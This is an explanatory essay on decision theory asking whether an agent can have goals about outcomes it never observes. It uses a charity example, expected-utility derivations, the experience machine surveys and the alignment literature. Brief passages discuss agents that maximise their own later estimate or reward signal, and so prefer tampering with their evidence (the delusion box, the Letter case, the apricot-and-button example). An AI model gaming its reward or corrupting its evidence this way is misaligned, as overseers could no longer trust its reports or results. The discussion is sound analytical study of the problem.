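# Whether an agent can have goals about consequences it will never observe

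## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person but sometimes an organisation or a machine, should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In the standard account, the agent chooses based on its beliefs and desires, which are both inside the agent. But many desires are about things outside the agent, including some it will never be able to check. For example, people write wills, bury time capsules and send money to strangers on other continents. Philosophers, decision theorists and researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) have asked whether such goals are coherent, and how they differ from goals about the agent's own experiences or estimates.

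Suppose Alice has some money to give away and wants a certain child in a distant country to live. She will never learn whether the child lives. She can spend the money in three ways: Nets pays for mosquito nets in the child's village, Clinic supports the local clinic, and Letter buys Alice a note that reports success whether or not the child lives.

| Option | Alice's credence that the child lives | True chance that the child lives | What would in fact happen | What Alice receives |
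|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 0.7 | 0.4 | The child lives | Nothing |
| Clinic | 0.5 | 0.6 | The child dies | Nothing |
| Letter | 0.2 | 0.2 | The child dies | A note reporting success |

A credence is the probability that an agent assigns to something. The true chance is the child's probability of surviving given the circumstances, regardless of what anyone believes. Alice's credence is too high for Nets and too low for Clinic. The true chance also doesn't settle the result, and in this example a child with a 0.4 chance would live while a child with a 0.6 chance would die. Alice knows neither the true chances nor the results. She receives no message under Nets or Clinic, and the note that comes with Letter gives her no evidence because she would get the same note whether the child lived or died.

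### Beliefs, wants and the sum that combines them

A decision procedure is a rule or program that takes an agent's information and returns an action. The usual procedure works on outcomes, which are ways things might turn out, described in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. Schwarz's lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, give the example of a prisoner deciding whether to confess. The description of an outcome can leave out the accomplice's sentence only if the prisoner doesn't care about it. Alice cares only about the child, so two outcomes are enough for her, but she would need four if she also wanted the note for its own sake.

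A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Alice's gives 1 if the child lives and 0 if the child dies. Schwarz distinguishes this number from pleasure and welfare, since a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children may be acting exactly in line with her utility function. On this account, people want states of the world. Someone who wants tea gets nothing they wanted from a certificate of ownership for a cup locked in a safe. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, similarly defines the desirability of a possible world as the degree to which you desire that it is actual. These definitions assume that there are desires about how the world actually is, so nobody can use them to prove to a sceptic that such desires exist.

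The procedure then works out an expected utility for each action a:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w), summed over all outcomes w

Here P(w | a) is the agent's credence in outcome w given action a, and U(w) is the utility of w. The procedure selects the action with the highest total. The total for Nets is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 for Clinic and 0.2 for Letter, so Alice pays for the nets. "Expected" here means a weighted average. Alice expects the child either to live or to die, and neither outcome has utility 0.7. Decision theorists disagree about whether "given a" should mean learning that one does a or bringing a about, but the two are equivalent in Alice's case. Because the weights are her own credences, 0.7 is the subjective expected utility of Nets. One could instead judge her choice by the true chances or by what actually happens.

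The formula does not require the agent to find out afterwards which outcome it got. Wentworth makes this point in a retrospective note to *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay on what human values are about, and contrasts it with how people usually think of utility, as something they will know later.

An observation is whatever reaches the agent from its environment at a given step, such as a camera image or a letter in the post. A history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations, which *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) writes as (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses nearly the same framework for AIXI, an idealised learning agent that no real computer could run, and assigns a utility to each possible history. It writes μ for the true environment and ν for an environment in general,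 which may be only the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. In Alice's case, ν is her beliefs, which give 0.7 where μ gives 0.4.

A latent variable is a quantity in the agent's model that its observations do not directly show. The child's survival is a latent variable for Alice, and so is most of what anybody thinks about. Wentworth points out that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes a teacher who shows strawberries to an AI system through a webcam. The system receives pixels and has to infer the strawberries, so they are latent variables too.

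After Alice chooses Nets, she observes nothing more, so her history is the same whether the child lives or dies. An observation-based utility function, which depends only on what the agent observes, must therefore assign both outcomes the same utility. Only a state-based utility function, which depends on the state of the world whether or not the agent observes it, can assign them different utilities.

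### The sceptical argument

A short argument purports to show that Alice cannot have the goal she seems to have.

1. What a decision procedure chooses depends only on its internal state at the moment of choice: its stored observations, its model, its credences and its utility function.
2. The actual consequences of the choice are not part of that state.
3. So the procedure cannot have goals about the actual consequences. At most it can have goals about its own representation of them.

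We can hold everything in Alice's head fixed and vary the village. In one version the child would live if she paid for nets, and in another the child would die even if she did. She pays for nets in both, so her behavior doesn't depend on whether the child would live, which is supposed to matter to her more than anything.

The classic source for the two premises is a philosophy paper, Fodor's (1980) *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*. It starts from the view that thinking is computation and that computation responds only to the form of its symbols, roughly their shape. Fodor pictures the mind as a computer whose senses write marks on a tape. The computer processes the marks in the same way whether they are accurate or a demon typed them to deceive it. Truth and reference are relations between the marks and the world, and the computer has no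 access to those relations.

Fodor's example is a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that appeared to stack blocks on request, report where they were, plan, and discuss its actions in passable English. The blocks didn't exist, but Winograd had arranged for the program's memory to hold the data it would have held if they did. Fodor calls it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He drew a conclusion about method, that a psychology restricted to what a mental process has access to can study belief but not knowledge, since knowledge requires truth. A separate argument is needed to show that what a process has access to limits what its goals can be about.

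*Do Humans Want Things?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar worry based on neuroscience. Blue jeans reflect about 10¹⁷ photons per second from each square centimetre in a windowless room and about 10²³ in bright sun, yet they look the same shade of blue in both. The retina passes on only differences from the local average light level, so the brain cannot directly encode a value for the absolute level. It is then unclear in what sense, if any, people want objective states of affairs. I would not put much weight on the physiology.

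The physiology supports the sceptical case less than it may seem to. One commenter replied that people can care whether they have $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, even though no nerve runs to the bank's computers. If a quantity is lost at the eye or ear, the brain cannot read it directly, but it might still represent it by inference.

Wentworth sees merit in both sides. Wentworth insists that people want others to actually be happy, not merely to look happy, but also grants that behaviour depends only on the agent's estimates. Wentworth calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, because the things people value are entries in their models of the world, and some of those entries, such as ghosts, may correspond to nothing.

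Replies to the argument dispute different steps. Step 1 is hard to dispute for a single choice, but accounts of learning give reason to question it over a series of choices, since the results of earlier choices can enter the state that produces later ones. Some philosophers dispute step 2 because they think an agent's surroundings help determine what its thoughts refer to. Most other replies accept both premises but deny that step 3 follows. Some of these hold that a choice computed from a model can still be about the world, and others separate what guides a choice from the standard for judging it. Examples of agents that turn down a chance to falsify their own evidence also bear on step 3, as does the question of whether a goal has to show in behaviour. Outcomes that arrive after the agent has stopped existing, and facts that no procedure can compute, are hard cases for all of these replies.

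### Four ways for a fact to be out of reach

Step 2 places the consequences out of the procedure's reach, which can mean conditions that differ greatly in severity. In the mildest, the agent does not know the fact when it chooses. Schwarz opens with an example. Rising water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and you have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If you block the right one, all ten live. If you block the wrong one, all ten die. If you block neither, only the shortest miner dies. The miners' location determines which action would turn out best, but you cannot base your choice on it because you do not know it.

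Every consequence of an action is out of reach in this sense, including tonight's dinner. The sceptical argument relies on no stronger sense, so if it is sound, it rules out wanting dinner as much as it rules out wanting a stranger's child to live. The fact that Alice will never hear from the village does not strengthen the argument.

A separate condition is that the agent never observes a fact, though somebody else could. She never hears, but a visitor to the village could look for the child. Wentworth gives the example of hoping that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere. Another example is paying someone to etch your name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that then leaves the solar system. You would mind if they left your name off, even though you might never find out.

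Other facts are beyond any experiment the agent could perform, even in principle. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, imagines a ship that leaves for a faraway supercluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time its passengers arrive and found a colony, the expansion of the universe will have carried them too far away for any message to get back. The question is whether the colony is worth founding for the sake of the people who will be happy there. The colonists will observe their own lives, so the colony is unobservable only for those who stayed behind. *The Fabric of Real Things* gives an example that nobody could check: the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. The essay treats this claim as meaningful and false. Someone who thinks a statement is meaningless unless a test could bear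 on it will reject the example, and presumably goals about such facts too.

The most severe condition concerns the agent's own resources. Some facts are not computable, meaning that no program can work them out in every case. For example, Wyeth and Hutter encounter the problem that no algorithm can determine which programs will keep producing predictions forever and which will eventually stop producing them. An agent could still have a credence about whether a particular program will continue forever, and could want it to.

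An agent has more trouble with a fact that its model cannot express, because the formula then has no outcome w to assign a number to. Wentworth mentions genetic engineering, which premodern thinkers may have had no way to represent in their world-models. Designers can face the same problem with agents that learn their own model of the environment, a case Hibbard considers. The designer has to describe the goal in advance and hope that the description matches something in the finished model. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. The reverse problem arises when a model includes something that doesn't exist, such as ghosts. This raises the question of what determines which facts a goal refers to.

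### What it can mean to have a goal about something

The word "goal" needs to be defined as carefully as "out of reach". Most literally, an agent has a goal about X when X is an input to its utility function. Hibbard describes thinking about two or more dogs that are out of sight.

The dogs are probably in the kitchen and, since there is no noise, probably resting, so Hibbard rates them as reasonably happy and counts that as a motive satisfied. The rating comes from a mental model rather than from anything Hibbard currently sees or hears. In the formal version, the utility function takes a pair (h, z), where h is the history and z is the sequence of internal states of the agent's learned model. The calculation therefore uses the model's variable for the dogs, not the dogs themselves. The sceptic disputes that this is enough for a goal about the dogs.

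On another reading, an agent has a goal about X when that goal best explains what the agent does. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on whose goals AI systems should serve, applies the word "agent" to anything that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals, and sets no threshold at which a robot becomes one. Economists who hold the "revealed preference" theory go further and treat preferences as just choices or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices and are distinct from them. On the explanatory reading, Alice's refusal of Letter is evidence that her goal is about the child, since a wish for good news would have led her to buy the note. But if she could not affect the child at all, her conduct would leave an observer with little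 to explain, and it would be hard to credit her with the goal however much she cared.

People also say that an agent has a goal about X when X is the right thing to judge it by. Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends a well-established view of this sort about desires, on which a desire that p is satisfied exactly when p is true. Whether anyone finds out is irrelevant, so what happens in the village determines whether Alice's desire is satisfied. For machines, the designer often sets the standard. *Environmental goals* gives the example of a designer who wants a machine to put one apricot on a plate. The machine receives only a video feed and a reward signal from a person who watches and presses a button. The button might be the sole input to the machine's utility function, and might also be the best explanation of everything the machine does, but the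 designer would still judge the machine by whether it put one apricot on the plate.

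## How a choice computed from a model can be about the world

The main reply to the sceptical argument is that an agent can care about the world even though its decision procedure can calculate only with an internal model. A walker planning a route to a lake does all the planning on a map, but wants to reach the lake itself. If the lake dried up years ago, even a well-planned route would be no use.

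The expected-utility formula keeps these roles separate. Alice's credences supply only the weights. The utilities are assigned to the child living or dying, so her confidence adds no utility of its own. If her goal were to be confident, her utility function would have to assign utilities to her states of mind, such as "Alice later believes that the child lived". This would be a different utility function, and it might favour a different action. The formula can therefore express a goal about the child or about Alice's beliefs, even though Alice does both calculations in her head.

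The sceptic allowed agents to have goals about their own representations, but the sceptic's premises count against those goals too. Suppose Alice wants to be confident next month that the child lived. That future confidence is a consequence of her choice, so, like the village, it is not part of her internal state today. Her confidence at the moment of choice is part of that state, but no action can change it. Applied consistently, the premises rule out goals about anything an agent's actions could affect. If a procedure can aim at a later entry in its own memory by using a model that predicts the entry, it can aim at a child's survival in the same way.

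The sceptic can still ask what makes part of Alice's model stand for this child rather than another child or nothing. This question about reference is a real one, but it also applies to a model of one's own future memory.

### Wanting a result and wanting a high estimate of it

An agent could choose actions by either of two procedures. The outcome procedure selects the action a with the highest expected utility, E[U | a]. The estimate procedure selects the action a with the highest E[V | a], where V is the agent's later estimate of U. Because Alice's U is always 1 or 0, her V is her later credence that the child lives.

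Under ordinary conditions the two procedures choose alike. Let d be whatever evidence the later self receives, which could be a letter, a rumour or silence. A later self that remembers its action and updates correctly will hold the estimate

V = E[U | a, d] = Σ P(w | a, d) × U(w), summed over all outcomes w

Before acting, the agent does not know which d it will receive, so it averages over the possibilities:

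E[V | a] = Σ P(d | a) × Σ P(w | a, d) × U(w), with the outer sum over d and the inner sum over w

Now take a single outcome w. The product P(d | a) × P(w | a, d) is the probability of getting both the evidence d and the outcome w. Adding these products over every possible d gives P(w | a), because some evidence or other must arrive, even if it is only silence. The double sum therefore shrinks to

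E[V | a] = Σ P(w | a) × U(w) = E[U | a]

This is the law of total expectation. Both procedures give every action the same score.

Suppose, unlike in the original example, that a visitor will report from the village after Alice pays for nets, and that the report is right nine times out of ten. Alice expects good news with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and good news would raise her credence to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. Bad news has probability 0.34 and would lower her credence to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21. Weighted by the probability of each report, the two credences average 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.7, her starting credence. The report may make her more confident, but she cannot plan to raise her confidence on average by collecting evidence that she will interpret correctly.

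Kaelbling (1998) deals with the same puzzle in a standard framework for agents that cannot observe the state of their surroundings, the partially observable Markov decision process. The agent keeps a belief state, a probability for each state the world might be in. In one example, an agent moves along a row of four squares. One square is the goal, the other three look identical, and each move has a 0.1 chance of going the wrong way. If the agent initially considers those three equally likely, then moves east and doesn't see the goal, it should assign a probability of 0.10 to the leftmost square and 0.45 to each of the other two. The update uses the old belief, the action and the observation, but not where the agent would like to be.

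The agent then chooses by a reward computed from its beliefs, weighting the reward in each state by the probability it assigns to being there. Kaelbling concedes that this looks strange, since the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". But the agent updates with a correct model of its world, so its beliefs match the true probabilities and the computed reward is the true expected reward. Alice has no guarantee that her credences are correct. She overrates Nets, and because the derivation uses her credences throughout, both of her procedures contain this error even though the law shows that they agree with each other.

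Everything changes if an action can corrupt the later estimate. Write V* for the estimate that the later self will actually hold, whether or not it is the correct one. Then

E[V* | a] = E[U | a] + the expected error of V*, given a

The estimate procedure counts an expected error in the pleasant direction as a benefit. The outcome procedure gives it no weight.

Letter shows how the two procedures differ. If Alice remembers buying the note, its arrival leaves her credence at 0.2, and both procedures rank Letter last. Suppose instead that she will mistake the note for an honest report and raise her estimate to 1. The estimate procedure then scores Letter at 1, against 0.7 for Nets, and selects Letter. The outcome procedure uses the same model and predicts the same deception, but it still scores Letter at 0.2. It needs no separate rule against self-deception, because its utility function covers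 only what happens to the child, and fooling Alice later does nothing for the child.

To be fooled, Alice would have to forget the purchase and also believe something false about where notes come from, for instance that a field worker writes one whenever a child survives. If she forgot the purchase but remembered how the options work, she could infer from the note that she bought Letter, since only Letter produces one, and she would again estimate 0.2.

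Even without deception, the two procedures can disagree if Alice forgets what she chose. She hears nothing after choosing either Nets or Clinic. If she will forget which one she chose and then consider them equally likely, her later credence will be 0.6 in either case. The estimate procedure therefore ranks them equally, while the outcome procedure ranks Nets higher, by 0.7 to 0.5. A drug that made Alice care about something easier to achieve instead of the child would also break the agreement between the procedures, because the derivation assumes that her later self estimates the same U.

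The two procedures usually agree, so an observer can easily mistake one for the other. If the credences are fixed, one can even rewrite Alice's goal in terms of histories by assigning each history the estimate that a correct reasoner would form from it. The procedures diverge when an agent can tamper with its own evidence, which AI researchers study with an imaginary device called the delusion box.

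### Results that no message can confirm

The outcome procedure requires credences about things the agent will never see, which raises the question of where they could come from. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, into one of the great voids between clusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be unable to affect us, even through intermediaries. No experiment of ours could then detect whether it still exists. Yudkowsky thinks it would be silly to conclude that it vanishes at that moment, since its disappearance would violate the conservation of energy and much of the rest of physics.

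Yudkowsky argues that believing in the photon doesn't license belief in just any undetectable thing, because it adds nothing to what we already believe. We assign probability to a set of simple equations, which we have tested on a great deal that we can see, and they imply that the photon continues to exist. If we accept the implications of our own beliefs, we must think the photon's continued existence at least as probable as the equations. Yudkowsky calls this belief in the implied invisible. Someone who thinks that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way out, with no reason to think so, believes in an additional invisible. No tested law implies that claim, so the tests that support the laws don't support it.

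The appeal to simplicity depends on what one counts. Yudkowsky uses two formal versions of Occam's razor, Solomonoff induction and minimum message length, which measure a theory by the length of its shortest description. If the equations fill a file of 100 bits, about 2¹⁰⁰ rival theories have files of similar length, and singling out the equations takes roughly 100 bits of evidence. Adding galaxies governed by the same equations doesn't lengthen the file, but adding a law that deletes photons once they are out of reach does. One commenter objected that a simulation's file must also include the starting positions of its particles. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since positions count whenever the theory's predictions depend on them. The objection doesn't weaken the case that the photon still exists, because we know where we sent it.

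Alice's credences come from the same kind of source. She has never seen this child, but she can know something about malaria, how well nets work and how charities deliver them. That knowledge rests on cases people have observed, and it implies a probability for the case she won't observe. A private conviction that this child is specially protected from harm would be an additional invisible, because that knowledge doesn't imply it. Yudkowsky advises leaving such claims at their prior probability.

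A claim about undetectable consequences can determine an agent's choice even if the agent thinks the claim is very unlikely. Yudkowsky mentions a contrived threat in which undetectable demons will torture an unimaginably large number of victims if you ever say a certain word. The agent's credence in the threat is tiny, but expected utility multiplies it by an enormous loss, and the product could outweigh every other consideration. Agents who care only about what they observe never face this problem with undetectable victims, so it is a drawback of having goals about the state of the world.

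Yudkowsky's example of a colony ship whose passengers can never report back makes the question about the photon practical, because anyone asked to help pay for the voyage has to decide whether there will be people at the other end. A commenter pointed out that the founders can affect the colony, but nothing that happens there can affect them later. *The Fabric of Real Things* explains how the founders can still refer to "the colony". They saw the shipyard that produced the ship, and they can follow the causal links forward from there.

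Another commenter saw nothing to argue about, because someone who thinks the universe stops at the limits of possible contact expects exactly the same experiences as someone who thinks it continues. This is a form of verificationism, the view that a claim is meaningless, or not worth disputing, unless its truth would make a difference to experience. Another sceptic held that existence is a relation between things. On this view, the photon stops existing relative to us when it can no longer affect us, and whether it exists relative to anything else is irrelevant.

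These objectors are right that the two people expect the same experiences, but those two people may still act differently. If the ship ceases to exist on the way, the voyage kills its passengers and wastes the money spent on it. If it doesn't, the voyage may give many people good lives. The founders have to decide which description to accept before launch. A third commenter proposed a test that fits the case better, setting aside as useless any model that rates all actions equally good. The colony passes that test. A verificationist could instead require that a claim make a difference to somebody's experience, and the colony passes that test too, because the colonists will have experiences. If only one's own experience counts, it is also pointless to dispute whether strangers feel pain in cases one will never hear about, and I think few people would accept that.

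One commenter answered the objection by pointing out that a person making a decision never interacts with their own future self either. The decision affects the future self, but the future self can't affect the decision. The commenter suggested that hunger leads people to produce a fed future self and compassion leads them to produce another person who feels better, so results one will observe don't differ essentially from results one won't. The same commenter imagined a sealed box that tortures a person for fifty years and then destroys all the evidence. Most of us wouldn't want anyone to build the box, and its secrecy doesn't make it any better.

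The reply is correct about the moment of choice, when dinner and the colony are both in the future and can only be predicted with a model. But it leaves out what happens afterwards. The diner finds out whether the food was good and can choose differently tomorrow, while the founders of the colony never find out whether they were wrong. That is a reason for the founders to be less sure of their model, and it may be a reason to spend their money closer to home, but it is no reason to think that they can't care how the colony turns out.

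### The claim that optimisation happens in the mind

*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, an essay about how powerful AI systems might plan, defends the claim in its title, which is close to the sceptic's conclusion. A planning system searches for good actions in its own model. If the model were perfect, searching it would amount to optimising the world. Real models contain errors, and a powerful search tends to find them, because a plan can score well either because it would work or because it exploits a mistake in the model. The essay's evidence is that two strong chess engines playing each other sometimes both estimate that they have a small advantage. Each steers towards positions that it rates highly, so the game moves towards the positions on which their ratings disagree most.

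Alice's choice is a simple case of this problem. She chose Nets partly because she overrates it, and given the true chances she should have chosen Clinic. If she made rough estimates for a thousand charities and picked the one with the highest estimate, it would probably rank first partly by luck. Comparing more charities would make this worse unless she discounted the estimates to correct for it. The essay likewise suggests that an agent can model the errors its own search tends to produce, and it treats much of science as a way of finding parts of a model that are reliable enough to support a long chain of planning.

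An agent that compares options has to do so in a model, because the options it doesn't take never happen in the world. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, an essay by Wentworth, illustrates this with a pile of rocks. Someone wants the heaviest rock that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They can work through the pile with a balance, keeping the best rock so far, or they can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same comparisons there. If they use the spreadsheet, they still have to go back to the pile and find the actual rock.

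That last step is why the slogan doesn't support the sceptic. Wentworth notes that the spreadsheet method can fail if the scale drifts, the measurements are too coarse, the file gets corrupted, or the person picks up the wrong rock. These are failures only for someone who wants a rock. Someone who wanted a good number in the right cell of a spreadsheet would have no reason to mind if file corruption happened to put one there. The person searches the spreadsheet under either goal, so where they search can't show which goal they have.

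*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* goes further and suggests that an agent might know how its model differs from reality and still maximise the reward that the model predicts. Somebody could build such an agent, but it would need to keep its information about what will really happen separate from the predictions that drive its choices, and ignore that information when the two conflicted. By contrast, when an agent that follows the outcome procedure learns that a prediction is wrong, its credences change, and so do the totals for its actions.

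The essay describes an agent of the other kind. When offered an action that would give it a huge amount of reward, the agent predicts that the reward would alter its mind and wreck the projects it now values, so it refuses. Like every agent, it evaluates the offer with its current model and goals, but it is evaluating the future of those projects. One commenter also doubted that good optimisation needs a good model, since companies keep finding ways to pay less tax through trial and error. That method would not help Alice, because it depends on seeing results, as a company can with its tax bill.

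### Whether people want more than the experience

This shows that an agent could want a result itself, not just the belief that it happened. Whether people do is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. In the original version, which Rowland (2017) quotes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, neuropsychologists offer to stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. In Nozick's 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, you would stay for the rest of your life and would not remember entering.

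The experience machine extends the Letter case to a whole life. It makes the person's later estimate wrong, and they can't correct it because they no longer remember plugging in. Someone who wants to have written a great novel and follows the estimate procedure should plug in, because they will later be sure that they wrote one. Under the outcome procedure the machine scores badly, because there will be no novel. Nozick expected nearly everybody to refuse, and used this to argue against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself.

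The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse a simulated life because they dislike giving up the life they have. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives had been a simulation and being offered the chance to disconnect. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes three versions of the question, in which the student's real self was not described, was in a maximum-security prison, or was a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people valued reality above all, they should want to leave in every version.

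In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios each. One was Nozick's own. Another concerned a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Respondents said what would be best for Boris for the rest of his life. The scenario used a stranger with a divided past so that neither option would count as keeping things as they were. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked American adults about a machine for themselves, and asked a separate group the same question but added that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own. Rowland reused the story of Boris but made the two lives equally happy.

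| Choice | Respondents | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine, Nozick's scenario | 79 | 84% |
| Leave the machine, real life unknown | 24 | 54% |
| Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
| Leave the machine for wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with far more pleasure in the machine | About 80 | 45% |
| Enter the machine, 2018 wording | 140 | 58% |
| The same, with friends and family already in machines | 101 | 32% |
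| Boris, with equal pleasure either way | 81 | 90% |

The drop from 84% to 45% between Nozick's scenario and the first Boris story is strong evidence that Nozick's question measures more than a love of reality. Weijers attributes about 16 percentage points of the drop to cleaner wording, such as removing reasons to fear a malfunction, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and another 12 to giving the stranger a past divided between machine and reality. The last two changes bear on status quo bias, an unjustified preference for leaving things as they are.

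De Brigard's results are weaker evidence than they appear from the percentages. Each group had 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13% chose reality once they were already in the machine, but that figure comes only from the prison version and may show little more than that people don't want to go to prison. Rowland also points out that De Brigard's reversal made the machine the status quo, so any status quo bias would now favour the machine. The Monaco version is the most informative, because half the students turned down a real life of wealth and success. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the usual refusal to status quo bias and risk aversion. He also points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life, but this example fits poorly because the other users of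 Second Life are real people.

Rowland's result points the other way, but critics object that respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good. They also object that the real life was no less pleasant, so anyone with the slightest suspicion that reality matters had reason to choose it. The result therefore can't show that people value reality very much, but it is better evidence on whether they care about anything beyond what they experience. An observation-based utility function would score Boris's two lives the same, and respondents who valued them equally should have split about evenly. Instead, 73 of 81 chose the real life, and only one of those 73 wrote that it made no difference. In the first Boris story, 45% chose reality for him even though he would enjoy his life much less, which supports the same conclusion.

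In the 2018 surveys, the machine would supply enhanced versions of the respondents' favourite people, and respondents would never notice the substitution. The share choosing reality fell from 58% to 32% when neither option would let them be with their actual friends and relatives. This suggests that many respondents chose reality to be with those particular people. Wanting a particular person even when a perfect imitation is available is a state-based goal.

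All these surveys are limited as evidence about goals like Alice's. They test theories of what is good for the person choosing, and the later ones tell respondents to ignore the effects on family, friends and society. Some respondents wouldn't ignore them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one who refused the machine because "I have responsibilities to others", and a philosopher who could not ignore a husband and son. Researchers class such answers as failures to accept the terms of the thought experiment. But these people refused for their families' sake, even though inside the machine they would have felt no loss and would never have learned what became of their families.

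## Subjective, objective and actual utility

Once Alice has paid for the nets, people can judge her choice by her own credences, by the true chances, or by what happens to the child. All three standards use her utility function. They differ in how they get from those utilities to a score for an action a:

Subjective expected utility: SEU(a) = Σ Cr(w | a) × U(w), where Cr is the agent's credence

Objective expected utility: OEU(a) = Σ Ch(w | a) × U(w), where Ch is the true chance

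Actual utility: AU(a) = U(w), where w is the outcome that would in fact follow a

The subjective total for Nets is 0.7, as before, and the objective total is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. The actual utility of Nets is 1, because the child lives.

| Option | Subjective expected utility | Objective expected utility | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Clinic | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Letter | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

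Nets has the highest subjective utility because Alice's credences overrate nets. It also has the highest actual utility, but for the unrelated reason that the child was lucky. Clinic has the highest objective utility because the true chances favour it.

Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies distinguished the same three standards in 1992, as Feldman (2006) explains in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*. They thought acts should be judged morally by the true chances of their outcomes. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that will probably kill the patient, but the patient recovers. They say the doctor acted wrongly by exposing the patient to an unnecessary risk. They would presumably say the same of Alice, who left the child with a 0.6 chance of dying when she could have reduced it to 0.4.

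Judging by actual utility requires a fact about what would have happened under each option that Alice turned down. The table assumes that the child would have died if Alice had supported the clinic, although the chance of survival was 0.6. Feldman notes that someone who thinks nature is indeterministic might deny that there is any such fact beyond the chance itself. In a deterministic world, chances that take every present fact into account are all 0 or 1, so objective expected utility is the same as actual utility. A determinist can therefore make sense of the 0.4 and the 0.6 only as chances relative to a partial description of the village, such as one that includes only its malaria rate and the condition of its clinic.

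### Credences as estimates

Alice might have arrived at 0.7 by averaging chances. Suppose she believes nets give the child either a 0.9 or a 0.5 chance, and considers the two equally likely. Her average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Oddie and Menzies recommend choosing by totals computed from such averages, since an agent can work them out without knowing the true chances.

These totals equal subjective expected utility if the agent's credences follow her beliefs about the chances. The philosopher David Lewis called this requirement the Principal Principle. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), he imagines a coin with an off-centre weight that has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses, but you are still certain that the chance of heads is 50%. Lewis says that you should then be 50% confident of heads on the next toss. The record is evidence about that toss only because it is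 evidence about the chance, and you are already certain of the chance.

So 0.7 is Alice's estimate of the objective expected utility of Nets. It is also her estimate of its actual utility, since she gives probability 0.7 to the actual utility being 1 and 0.3 to its being 0. When she maximises subjective expected utility, she chooses the option whose actual utility she estimates to be highest. She has to use her credences to make this estimate, but the estimate is about how things will go for the child.

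If Alice learned the true chances, she should switch to Clinic. Bradley argues in *Chance as a Guide to Life* that when two actions can each lead to the same good outcome or the same bad one, and you know the chances, you should choose the action with the higher chance of the good outcome. Bradley derives this rule from the idea that, other things being equal, it is better to have a higher chance of what you want.

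Chances should guide only people who have no better information. Bradley gives the example of learning that everyone will be carrying an umbrella tomorrow, which tells you more about tomorrow's rain than today's chance of rain does. Suppose a doctor who knows the true chances advises Alice to choose Clinic, and an oracle who knows what would actually happen advises her to choose Nets. Alice should listen to the oracle, because she wants the child to live, not just to have a good chance of living. Bradley doubts that the two could disagree in this way, because if anyone had such access to the future, the present chances would already have to reflect it. But even if there could be no oracle, imagining one helps to show that Alice wants the chances as a guide to what would actually happen.

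### Other uses of "objective" and "subjective"

Writers on decision theory also use "objective" and "subjective" in other senses, and the same theory can get both labels. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which means an extra dollar counts for less the richer a person is. Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* describes this rule as objective in two ways, because it takes the probabilities as given and assigns everyone the same utility function.

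In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern still took probabilities as given, but they let each person have their own utilities and showed how to derive them from choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff gets a utility of 1 and Amsterdam gets 0. If this person is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

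Leonard Savage extended the method in 1954 to choices where nobody supplies the odds. His example is a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing whether it is rotten. If the cook's preferences among such options are consistent enough, they determine the cook's probabilities as well as utilities. For instance, a cook who would rather win a prize if the egg is good than win the same prize if it is rotten must think the egg is more likely to be good than rotten.

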